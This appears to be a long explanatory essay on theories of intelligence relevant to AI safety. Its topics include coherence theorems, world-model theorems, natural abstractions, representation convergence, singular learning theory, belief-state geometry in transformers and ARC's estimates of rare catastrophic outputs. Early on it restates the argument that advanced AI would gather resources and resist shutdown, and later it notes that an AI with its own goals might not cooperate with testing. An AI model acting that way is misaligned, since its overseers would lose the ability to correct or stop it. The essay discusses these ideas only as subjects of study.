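An agent whose preferences run in a circle will keep paying for swaps that bring it back to where it started, a series of trades philosophers call a money pump. Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave the example of someone with such preferences who wastes a lot of money on taxis between San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland (cited in *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital).

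Safety researchers built a general argument on examples like this. They said that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies, so it will act like an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent would probably also gather resources and resist being shut down, whatever its goal.

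In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems cited for this argument and found that none links dominated strategies to expected utility in the way the argument requires. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected-utility maximisation from four axioms, but losing money plays no part in it. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it is about avoiding dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

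Several readers replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is obviously a coherence theorem and that Thornley's definition was unusually strict. They may be right about what the term means, but someone still has to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must satisfy the axioms.

The hardest axiom to defend is completeness, which requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You might not prefer either one to the other. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. It probably wouldn't, in which case you have a preferential gap and your preferences are incomplete.

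A money pump can exploit gaps too. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You don't prefer them to the album, so you might swap. You don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so you might swap again, which leaves you with the egg but without the dollar. But your preferences didn't require you to make both swaps. Thornley suggests avoiding the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. After the first swap, you would keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar you gave up. He proves that following this rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent without that foresight might still lose money, but the cause could be its ignorance rather than its preferences.

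The problem also affects the other axioms. Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four in 2022, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Decision theorists doubted completeness long before safety researchers did. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Theorists can represent an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of utility functions, and treat it as preferring one option to another only when the functions agree. One function might put the album far above the egg, and another far below. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists require only that an agent could fill in its gaps without contradicting itself. The paper also points out that maximising expected utility can leave an agent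 with limited computing power worse off.

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell answered with *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which needs no traders. Suppose a robot can move to any of three warehouse bays each minute, and only its position at the end of the day matters. The robot always stays where it is, so it chooses bay 1 over bay 2 when it starts in bay 1, and bay 2 over bay 1 when it starts in bay 2. If this behaviour is optimal, each of those bays must be worth at least as much as the other, so they must be worth the same. The same reasoning applies to bay 3. The robot therefore can't be doing its best to achieve any goal that makes one final position better than another.

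The theorem also answers a common complaint, mentioned in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if you assign high utility to whatever the system did. This works if utility can depend on every step along the way, but not if it depends only on the final state. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a non-trivial requirement for agents trying to bring about distant outcomes.

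But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't refute Thornley, because its agent has no memory apart from the state of the world, and Thornley's agent avoids the money pump by remembering what it turned down. Wentworth and Lorell also stress that they left out uncertainty, and that their proof fails if the agent can't see what state it is in. One reader asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to be the kind of maximiser their theorem describes, since an agent that can be represented as a maximiser need not be one internally. Nobody in the exchange had a good argument for expecting a superintelligence to be one.

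Any agent, human or artificial, acts as an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences are complete, meaning it can compare any two options, and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. Whether a trained AI has such preferences depends on its training. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises companies for collecting data on human preferences by making people choose between two answers, without letting them call the answers incomparable. If models trained on this data turned out to have complete preferences, the reason might be how the data was collected rather than a law of intelligence.

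### Must it contain a model of the world?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which is supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* why it falls short. Under several strong assumptions, the theorem shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with one definite action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this rule as a model, but the rule could prescribe the same action in every state. For example, in a house so cold that the heating should always be on, a switch jammed in the "on" position would count as a model of the house.

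The question stayed open because machines seemed to do well without models of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to it directly. Many later systems learned to act without anyone giving them an explicit model.

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For some failure rate δ, the agent must achieve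 every goal of depth up to n with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

Someone can then work out the world's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. We tell a robot that it can succeed in two ways. It can step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times, or it can step right, then push ten times and have it open more than r times. When r is 2, stepping right succeeds 62% of the time, so a perfect robot steps right. When r is 3, stepping left succeeds 65% of the time, so it steps left. Because the robot switches between r = 2 and r = 3, we can infer, without watching it push the door, that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. Longer sequences would narrow the range.

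Doing this for every state and action recovers a complete model. If the true probability of some transition is p and the estimate is p̂, then

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.3, the formula allows these errors:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
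| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.065 | 0.020 |

An agent that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have learned an accurate model if it does so on long enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could misjudge the event's probability by nearly 0.005, almost five times its true value. Many of the accidents that safety researchers worry about are rare in this sense.

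Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely that action is to work.

They tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents that learned from longer records of random wandering could pursue deeper goals. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly as 1/√n, the rate in the formula. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered accurate models on average. This suggests that the assumptions are stricter than necessary, at least in a world with only 2,000 probabilities to learn.

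*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that see only part of the world's state and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below a half. A robot that flips a coin to decide between stepping left and right always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, but we can learn nothing about the door from its choices. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to handle only goals that offer two alternative sequences, and that for these the error can shrink about as fast as (log n)/n.

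An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt concerns agents that cope with changes to the world rather than new goals. In Levine's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with a known probability and gradually raises that probability. The point at which the agent switches treatments reveals its implicit estimate of how well each one works. Coping with such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can often manage knowing only that smoke and fire go together, but if someone brings in a smoke machine, it has to know which causes which.

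These are probably the best results so far about what capable agents have in common, because they don't depend on how anyone built or trained the agent. The main objection is that they establish very little about the agent's mind. They prove that the policy encodes a model but, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A gigantic table listing the right move for every goal would also encode a model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how people already use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and policies that contain a model only implicitly. The goals in the proof are also close to being questions about probability, so it isn't very surprising that good answers contain the probabilities.

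A further difficulty for safety is that the method relies on the agent pursuing whatever goal we give it. An AI with goals of its own might not cooperate, and we would then have to look for its model of the world inside the network. Interpretability researchers have found something like belief states in small transformers. Someone also has to list the world's states in advance, such as "door open", and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent divides up the world in the same way.

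### Would different minds share concepts?

Wentworth thinks a wide range of minds in the same environment would often arrive at roughly the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are much more useful than others. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, we could hope to find human concepts inside an AI and use them to state its goals. It would also help with Soares's diamond program, which had no way to find the carbon in its own hypotheses.

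*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a kind of concept that can be proved translatable. A latent variable is something not directly observed that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose a room contains two groups of 1,000 thermometers, each with its own random error of about one degree. The readings in the two groups are related because all the thermometers measure the same temperature. Once you know the temperature, the readings in one group don't help you predict those in the other, since the errors are independent. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. You can also work out the temperature almost exactly from either group alone, because averaging reduces the error to about 0.03 degrees. They call this redundancy. A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent.

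If X₁ and X₂ are the two sets of observations and Λ is the latent variable, the conditions are

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon,\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon,$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, and ε is a small number.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the thermometers, but Bob thinks in completely different terms. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that Bob's variables account for everything the two groups have in common. Both groups carry the information about temperature, so Bob's variables must determine the temperature. He might think about the average energy of molecules, or keep a list of all the readings in the first group, but either way, Alice's concept would be a function of his.

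They also prove the converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that her concept will translate whatever Bob's variables are, it must be a natural latent. Bob could use either group of readings as his variable, so Alice must be able to calculate her concept from either one.

The theorem also applies when its conditions are met only approximately, as is usually the case in practice. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does it again. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

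The result applies to any two minds that meet the conditions, and Levine calls it a "first answer" to whether an alien mind could have concepts that we can't express. But the conditions exclude many cases. Alice and Bob must agree in their predictions and in how they divide the observations into parts. Many relationships also have no natural latent. For example, with two single thermometers instead of two groups, neither reading would be enough to determine the temperature, so redundancy would fail.

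Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's variables contain the information. Bob might never calculate the temperature or have any use for it. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that he would use it. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the two groups, so a mind with limited capacity would benefit from using it. This is plausible, but they haven't proved it. Even if a translation exists, it could also be too long to be practical.

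Yudkowsky, the best-known sceptic, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth calls this claim the main source of their disagreement. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right, and thinks that if Yudkowsky is right, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his earlier statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron inside an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts related to action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. Whether something is "easy to understand", for example, depends partly on the thinker, and an AI that never experiences effort might have no such concept. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) also depend heavily on the thinker's workings.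 If so, natural abstraction might hold for concepts in physics but not for the concepts that alignment needs most.

A commenter responded that an AI that must predict people will need to model what they want, so it should represent human values as facts about its environment. Another objected that what people pursue differs from what they claim to value, and that neither may be coherent enough to extend to new circumstances. The first commenter seems right, but a system could model human values accurately without adopting them. Wentworth himself doesn't expect ordinary training to reliably point an AI at a chosen concept, even if the AI already has that concept.

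### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that convergence is already happening. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have the concepts before they hear the words. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that AI models converge on a shared statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or one learns from images and another from text.

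Huh and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing which inputs different networks represent similarly. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are close together. Researchers can give photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then compare each photograph's nearest neighbours with its caption's. If each has ten neighbours and four match, the overlap is 0.4. Huh and colleagues found that this overlap increased as models became more capable.

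*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, February 2026) argued that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly for reasons unrelated to convergence. Some scores rise because larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives two 12-layer networks 144 chances of a good match and two 80-layer networks 6,400. After correcting for both effects, Gröger and colleagues found that the overlap in nearest neighbours remained, but found little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models increasingly place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances.

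This result is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues showed that Gröger and colleagues' correction for choosing the best layer could have removed a real effect, and they consider global convergence an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters using centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the whole pattern of similarities among inputs. Untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the networks less alike. The remaining similarity was greatest in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where the models reasoned badly. The paper attributes this similarity to shared architecture and data. Untrained networks have learned nothing,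 so their high score can't show that they converged on a picture of reality. A high score therefore means little without a baseline, and the drop after training doesn't rule out the local kind of convergence that Gröger and colleagues found.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that two models can match because both have learned the same spurious correlation. For example, classifiers that recognised cows by the pasture behind them would have agreed closely with each other. The paper suggests that, to show a representation is about cows, researchers would have to examine how a system uses it in a task.

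Unlike the theorems, these comparisons cover only networks that learned from similar data. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions in human concepts, so the networks may have converged on our way of describing the world. That would be useful for aligning language models but would tell us little about an intelligence with a different history.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if models and brains both approximate the same reality, better models should resemble brains more closely. But such a resemblance might not be independent evidence that they do, because language models learn from text that human brains produced, and the resemblance could come from that text.

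*Convergence Without Understanding* points out that many mammals have similar edge detectors in their early visual systems, which it attributes to the statistics of natural images, while the systems that plan and act on what the animal sees differ greatly between species. Mammals also inherited much of their anatomy from common ancestors, so this isn't a clean test of whether minds converge independently. Still, it fits Yudkowsky's guess that minds will agree more about what the world is like than about what to do with it.

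## Can the study of trained networks become a theory of intelligence?

Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers can train a neural network and record every number in it at every step. They also know its design, its data, its task and the rule that adjusts its parameters, because engineers chose them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* argues that networks are still hard to explain because these known ingredients interact in ways that are very hard to calculate. According to *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, engineers control only a few settings during training, and no concise theory predicts from them what the network will become.

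Several groups are trying to find such a theory. If they succeed, they will understand the networks that companies build, but they will understand intelligence in general only if the laws they find also hold for minds that work in other ways.

### Singular learning theory

Training lowers a network's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its data. Many parameter settings can give the same loss. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which measures how much the parameters can vary without changing the loss.

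A network with only two parameters, u and v, might have a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the best settings form a line. The settings with a loss below some small number ε form a strip around that line, and if ε becomes 100 times smaller, the strip becomes 10 times narrower. If the loss is u² + v² instead, there is a single best setting, and the settings with a loss below ε form a disc around it. Making ε 100 times smaller then makes the disc's area 100 times smaller.

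The learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. The volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. If the data determine all d of a network's parameters, λ is d/2, and each direction in which the parameters can move freely lowers it. A network with a billion parameters may therefore have learned a much simpler solution than its size suggests.

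Now suppose a learner follows Bayes' rule. It starts with some probability on every setting and updates on n examples. The probability it ends up giving to the region around a particular solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe showed that, approximately,

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where L is the solution's average loss per example and the logarithm is natural. The learner prefers regions with low free energy, so it trades accuracy against complexity, and accuracy matters more as the examples accumulate.

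Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's, but its learning coefficient is 5 higher. Given n examples, the learner favors the complex solution once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, which happens at about n = 4,170.

| Examples | Gain in accuracy, 0.01n | Cost of complexity, 5 log n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the simple solution |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the simple solution |
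| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the complex solution |

The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including one for each region's initial probability. In this example, a difference of 1 in those terms would move the threshold by a little over 100 examples. The switch would still be abrupt, which makes the theory attractive to people who worry about AI systems suddenly acquiring new abilities.

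However, engineers train networks with gradient descent, not Bayes' rule. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work on small networks in which both methods jumped between solutions and the estimated λ jumped at the same time. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands the connection in general.

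Hoogland and colleagues then looked for stages in the training of two small transformers. To estimate λ, they sampled parameter settings near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and measured how much higher the samples' average loss was than the current loss. They treated each plateau in the estimate as a boundary between stages, and only then examined what the network had learned in each stage.

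The first transformer was a language model with about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps it learned which words tend to follow which. By step 6,500 it was using word positions and had learned common short phrases. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

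The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. At first it made predictions without using the examples. It then learned to use them, and later got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages.

This is good evidence that measuring λ can reveal changes worth investigating before anyone knows what they are, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation of why they happen. In both networks λ fell during some stages, whereas in the usual account, as in the table, a learner becomes more accurate by becoming more complex. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no one has fully explained these stages. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they repeated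 the training from different random starting points, though they don't claim that other transformers would develop the same way.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, put the theory to a harder test by checking whether its measurements would pick out the parts of a network that other methods had already shown to matter for a task. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved copies from different points in its training, and gave it strings of nested brackets to complete. By removing parts of the network and altering their outputs, they found that 26 of 144 components keep track of which brackets are open. Removing the information about open brackets from the components that write it reduced the model's accuracy on closing brackets from 61% to 15%, while removing equally large random pieces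 of information hardly affected it.

Ji and colleagues compared these effects with the geometry of the loss. In the finished model, removing components with a higher estimated λ tended to do more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, although they had not worked out which components handle that task. Measurements of single components also missed redundancy. Eight attention heads in the first layer could largely replace one another, so removing all eight did far more damage than the separate removals suggested. Summing the geometric measurements of the eight heads didn't capture this joint effect.

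Ji and colleagues' most awkward finding for the theory concerns how people estimate λ in large models. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. It was therefore no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network, which λ describes. When Ji and colleagues kept their samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss was almost exactly a simple bowl. Statisticians have measured the curvature of such bowls for decades without singular learning theory, and what the theory could add to that curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate.

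The standard estimate is still useful. It tracked the development of one thing the model learned, the distance back to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the strictly local measures did. But the theory may not explain why it is useful. One model and one artificial task can't settle the matter, especially since curvature missed the stages in Hoogland and colleagues' smaller network.

Two networks can have the same training loss but behave differently outside the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes λ as a way to tell such networks apart. AISI would like to know whether λ could also predict when a model becomes more or less honest, so that developers could intervene during training, but the evidence so far covers only phrases, brackets and straight lines.

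### How a predictor keeps track of a hidden process

Unlike singular learning theory, computational mechanics specifies what a network should represent. Physicists developed the theory to study prediction in chaotic systems, and it describes what a predictor has to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

Consider a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this for ever. You know the rule, but you start watching at an unknown point in the cycle. Each digit lets you update your beliefs about where the machine is:

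| Digits seen | Next comes the fixed 0 | Next comes the fixed 1 | Next comes the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After two 1s in a row, you know exactly where the machine is, because the first must be the fixed 1 and the second the random digit. The first and third rows have the same prediction for the next digit but different beliefs about where the machine is. If the next digit is a 1, someone in the third row will be certain that a random digit follows, while someone in the first row will give that a probability of 2/3. A predictor that merged the two rows would predict the next digit just as well but would do worse on later ones.

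In general, let η be the list of probabilities for the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table of the probabilities of printing x while moving from one state to another. After seeing x, the new beliefs are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where multiplying by **1** adds up the entries of the list, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer keeps such beliefs. They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. A belief about which state the process is in consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Plotting every belief that an ideal observer of Mess3 can reach produces a fractal.

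Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter and never showed it the hidden states. At each position, the transformer represented the letters so far as a list of 64 numbers. They then used a linear probe, which fits weighted sums of a network's internal numbers to a target, to look for the ideal observer's beliefs. The probe found a flat plane within the 64 dimensions in which the network's representations traced out the fractal.

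A flexible enough fitting method might find a fractal anywhere, so the researchers tested for this. A probe fitted on 20% of the data worked on the other 80%. Randomly reassigning the beliefs to the wrong inputs, while keeping their overall shape, made the picture collapse to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

In Mess3, beliefs closely match predictions for the next letter, so it is hard to tell which of the two the network represents. A second process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Beliefs and predictions are easier to tell apart here, because many of the process's 36 belief states predict the same next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The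 beliefs appeared only in all the layers taken together, not in any single layer.

A theory predicted a strange and specific shape inside a network before anyone looked, and the experiment found it, which is rare in this field. But the processes had only three to five hidden states, and finding beliefs in a network doesn't establish that it uses them. For natural language, a full set of beliefs would also need far more dimensions than any transformer has.

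Later work has addressed each of these limits. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) identified an algorithm that lets attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, perform a constrained form of belief updating.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how many dimensions a network uses to represent several processes at once. They ran five independent processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs a single arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves did not show that there were five processes. Beliefs about one process need 2 dimensions, so five separate sets of beliefs need 10, while beliefs about every joint combination need 3⁵ − 1, or 242. The network used about 10, although in some of the experiments it could have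 used more. When the processes were slightly dependent on one another, so that separate beliefs lost some accuracy, networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. A model of the real world might likewise use fewer dimensions by treating unrelated things separately.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies six ordinary language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, instead of toy networks. The researchers gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters from a hidden process it had not been trained on, so the model had to work out both the process and its current state. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Interventions supported the view that the models use these beliefs. Replacing the relevant part of a model's activity with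 an unrelated belief made its predictions much worse, while replacing it with the correct belief left them about as good as before.

The models were far from ideal observers, even though the researchers had selected processes that the models predicted well. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that remembers only the last three to five letters, and the smallest model sometimes did no better than one that remembers a single letter. A model's internal layers often held better predictions than its final output, so a model can have good beliefs and not act on them, even in a simple guessing game.

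These results complement the theorems of Richens and colleagues, which do not establish how an agent represents its model of the world. In these transformers, researchers have found the beliefs and changed them. They could do so because they knew the hidden process and could calculate the correct beliefs in advance. Nobody can calculate them for a model trained on internet text.

### Explanations that compete with sampling

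The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, wants explanations that don't depend on a person recognising something familiar inside a network. By "explanation", ARC means something a computer can use to estimate how a network behaves on average over some range of inputs. For safety, the most important quantity to estimate is the probability that the network does something catastrophic.

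The obvious alternative is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and counting the outcomes. Suppose a network has two internal safeguards that each fail on 1 in 10,000 inputs, and harm follows only if both fail. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail on 1 in 100 million inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has a 99% chance of seeing no harm, and would then learn little about how rare it is.

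ARC's approach starts by presuming that things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which here gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. If someone then discovers that a certain phrase disables both safeguards and occurs in 1 input in 100,000, the estimate has to rise about a thousandfold. Christiano and his colleagues call this reasoning heuristic because, unlike a proof, it can be overturned by a new consideration. It is attractive because it might work for systems far too messy to prove anything about.

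The results so far are modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activity beat plain sampling, but sampling that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still. ARC hopes its methods will help in cases where such a search would fail because the dangerous input is too hard to find. It has since aimed to match the accuracy of sampling, using the same amount of computing, by analysing a network's structure. It has also published tiny trained networks, with fewer than 1,500 parameters, as challenges for others to explain. A method that struggles with these networks is very far from working on a model with a trillion parameters, but a general method that succeeded on them might apply to networks of any design.

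### Do interpretability researchers still want full understanding?

ARC wants explanations that computers can use, while most interpretability researchers want explanations for people. Many of them once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* notes that interpretability has recently split into an ambitious camp, which still hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants methods that help in particular cases.

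Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, publicly joined the pragmatic camp in December 2025. It proposed starting from problems that matter for AI safety, trying the simplest method first, and judging the work by measurable success on a task. The team had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious tool meant to split a network's activity into features that people can name, only to find that simple linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests.

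Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for ambitious research in the same month. He argued that researchers who understand why a system misbehaves can repair the cause and have some idea of when the repair will hold. If they only remove the symptom, they must wait to see whether it returns. He also argued that progress in ambitious work can be measured by how small a circuit researchers can find that still accounts for a behaviour. He and his colleagues had trained transformers with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, and found much smaller circuits for simple tasks in them than in ordinary transformers.

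Gao's argument about repairs is persuasive, and Soares made the same argument for theory in general. But transformers with so few active weights are much more expensive to train for a given level of performance, so companies have little reason to use them. Levine hopes that mathematicians can find better ways to make networks legible from the start. He suggests that two AI systems could behave alike even though one is much easier to understand, just as two organisms can look alike even though one has genes that make it much better able to evolve.

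Ji and colleagues' work on brackets suggests how far researchers are from fully understanding an ordinary model. They had a task with a known algorithm, a small model by current standards, and every tool they wanted. When they kept only the information that, by their account, the main components should carry, the model retained about 76% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. This is impressive for a human description of a billion-parameter network, but it leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained for a single skill, which the model has only partly mastered.

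A pragmatic team could achieve all its goals without producing a theory of intelligence, but its work might still help theorists. Much of the mathematics of training now concerns things that interpretability researchers first noticed, such as induction circuits. The turn towards practical work has left fewer people aiming directly at a theory, but it may not have slowed the discovery of facts for a theory to explain.

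### Laws of training

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* bases its case for learning mechanics largely on such facts. It compares learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. One law it describes concerns the step size in gradient descent.

Suppose the loss near its minimum is ½sx², where x is a parameter and s is the sharpness, or curvature. The slope is sx, so a step of size η changes x to

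$$x' = x - \eta s x = (1-\eta s)\,x.$$

If ηs is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and x diverges. With a step size of 0.1, this happens when the sharpness exceeds 20. When engineers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and stay near it, yet the loss still falls over the long run.

Theorists can explain much of this. Real losses aren't perfect bowls, and the oscillations that begin at the limit push the network towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Calculations based on this idea closely match the paths networks take in experiments. Theorists can't yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

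Another result has saved companies money by letting engineers find the best step size on a small network and use it on a large one. The best step size normally changes as networks get wider, so engineers have to search for it again at great expense. Theorists studied what happens as the width goes to infinity and found a way to scale the settings so that the best step size stays nearly constant. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works in practice, because real networks are much narrower than it assumes.

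Image generators with different architectures, trained on the same data, also produced nearly identical images when given the same random noise to start from. This is good evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible, because if the details of the design mattered a great deal, a theory would have to treat each design separately. The result fits with the more disputed claim that different networks' representations converge.

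These are real laws with tested predictions, and agent foundations has few results of that kind. But they describe how a network settles into a solution, not what the solution means or what the network will do with it. The theory's supporters accept this and think interpretability will have to connect the laws to that meaning and behavior. They see singular learning theory as an attempt to reach the same goal with different tools.

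### What would carry over to other minds?

The history of flight offers some hope that a theory of one kind of machine can explain more than that machine. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes how engineers built aeroplanes largely by trial and error, which prompted a theory of aerodynamics that then explained how birds fly. The theory applied to both because birds and aeroplanes move through the same air. Whether a theory of neural networks will also explain other minds depends on how much those minds have in common with the networks.

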